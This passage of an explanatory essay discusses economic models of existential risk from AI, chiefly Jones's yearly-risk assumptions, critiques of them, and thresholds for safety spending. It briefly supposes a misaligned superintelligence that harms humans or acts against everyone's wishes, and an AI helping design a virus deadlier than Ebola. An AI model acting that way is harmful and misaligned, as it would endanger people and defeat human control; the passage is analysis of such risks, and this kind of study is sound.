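In the talk, he distinguished this kind of misuse from the danger posed by the machines themselves. He suggested that nuclear weapons have been manageable because few people have them, whereas everyone might have access to an AI model that could help design a virus deadlier than Ebola, with symptoms appearing only after three months. To illustrate the danger from the machines, he asked how people would react to an alien spaceship near Pluto on its way to Earth, and quoted the computer scientist Stuart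 Russell's question of how to keep power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves. The weak-link argument supports only the worry about misuse. An AI system that could act against everyone's wishes might also attack weak links, but the argument gives no reason to expect that it would.

### An assumed probability

The most serious objection to this work is that it assumes a probability of disaster instead of deriving one. Jones wrote that the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in his simple model were "completely made up". *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also objects that Jones and others assume a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with people's) would harm humans. An economist should ask what such a machine would gain by harming people or by helping them. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, began to address this gap by setting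 out scenarios that combine existential risk with economic growth.

Jones replies that he never meant to provide an exact answer. His second model calculates a cut-off that readers can compare with whatever probability they believe, so it does not require an estimate. The argument for safety spending depends even less on a precise estimate, because a small risk is enough to justify spending a good deal of money.

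The reply works better for spending than for the decision to build. With γ at 2 and no medical benefits, someone who puts the risk of fast-growing AI at 4% should go ahead and someone who puts it at 6% should stop, but the model doesn't show which estimate is right. The model also lets growth and danger vary independently, although Jones began from the idea that they go together. If more powerful AI is more dangerous, the decision depends on how much risk the additional growth brings. In his model with γ at 2 and unchanged mortality, moving from 10% growth to an immediate singularity justifies at most 2.4 percentage points of extra risk.
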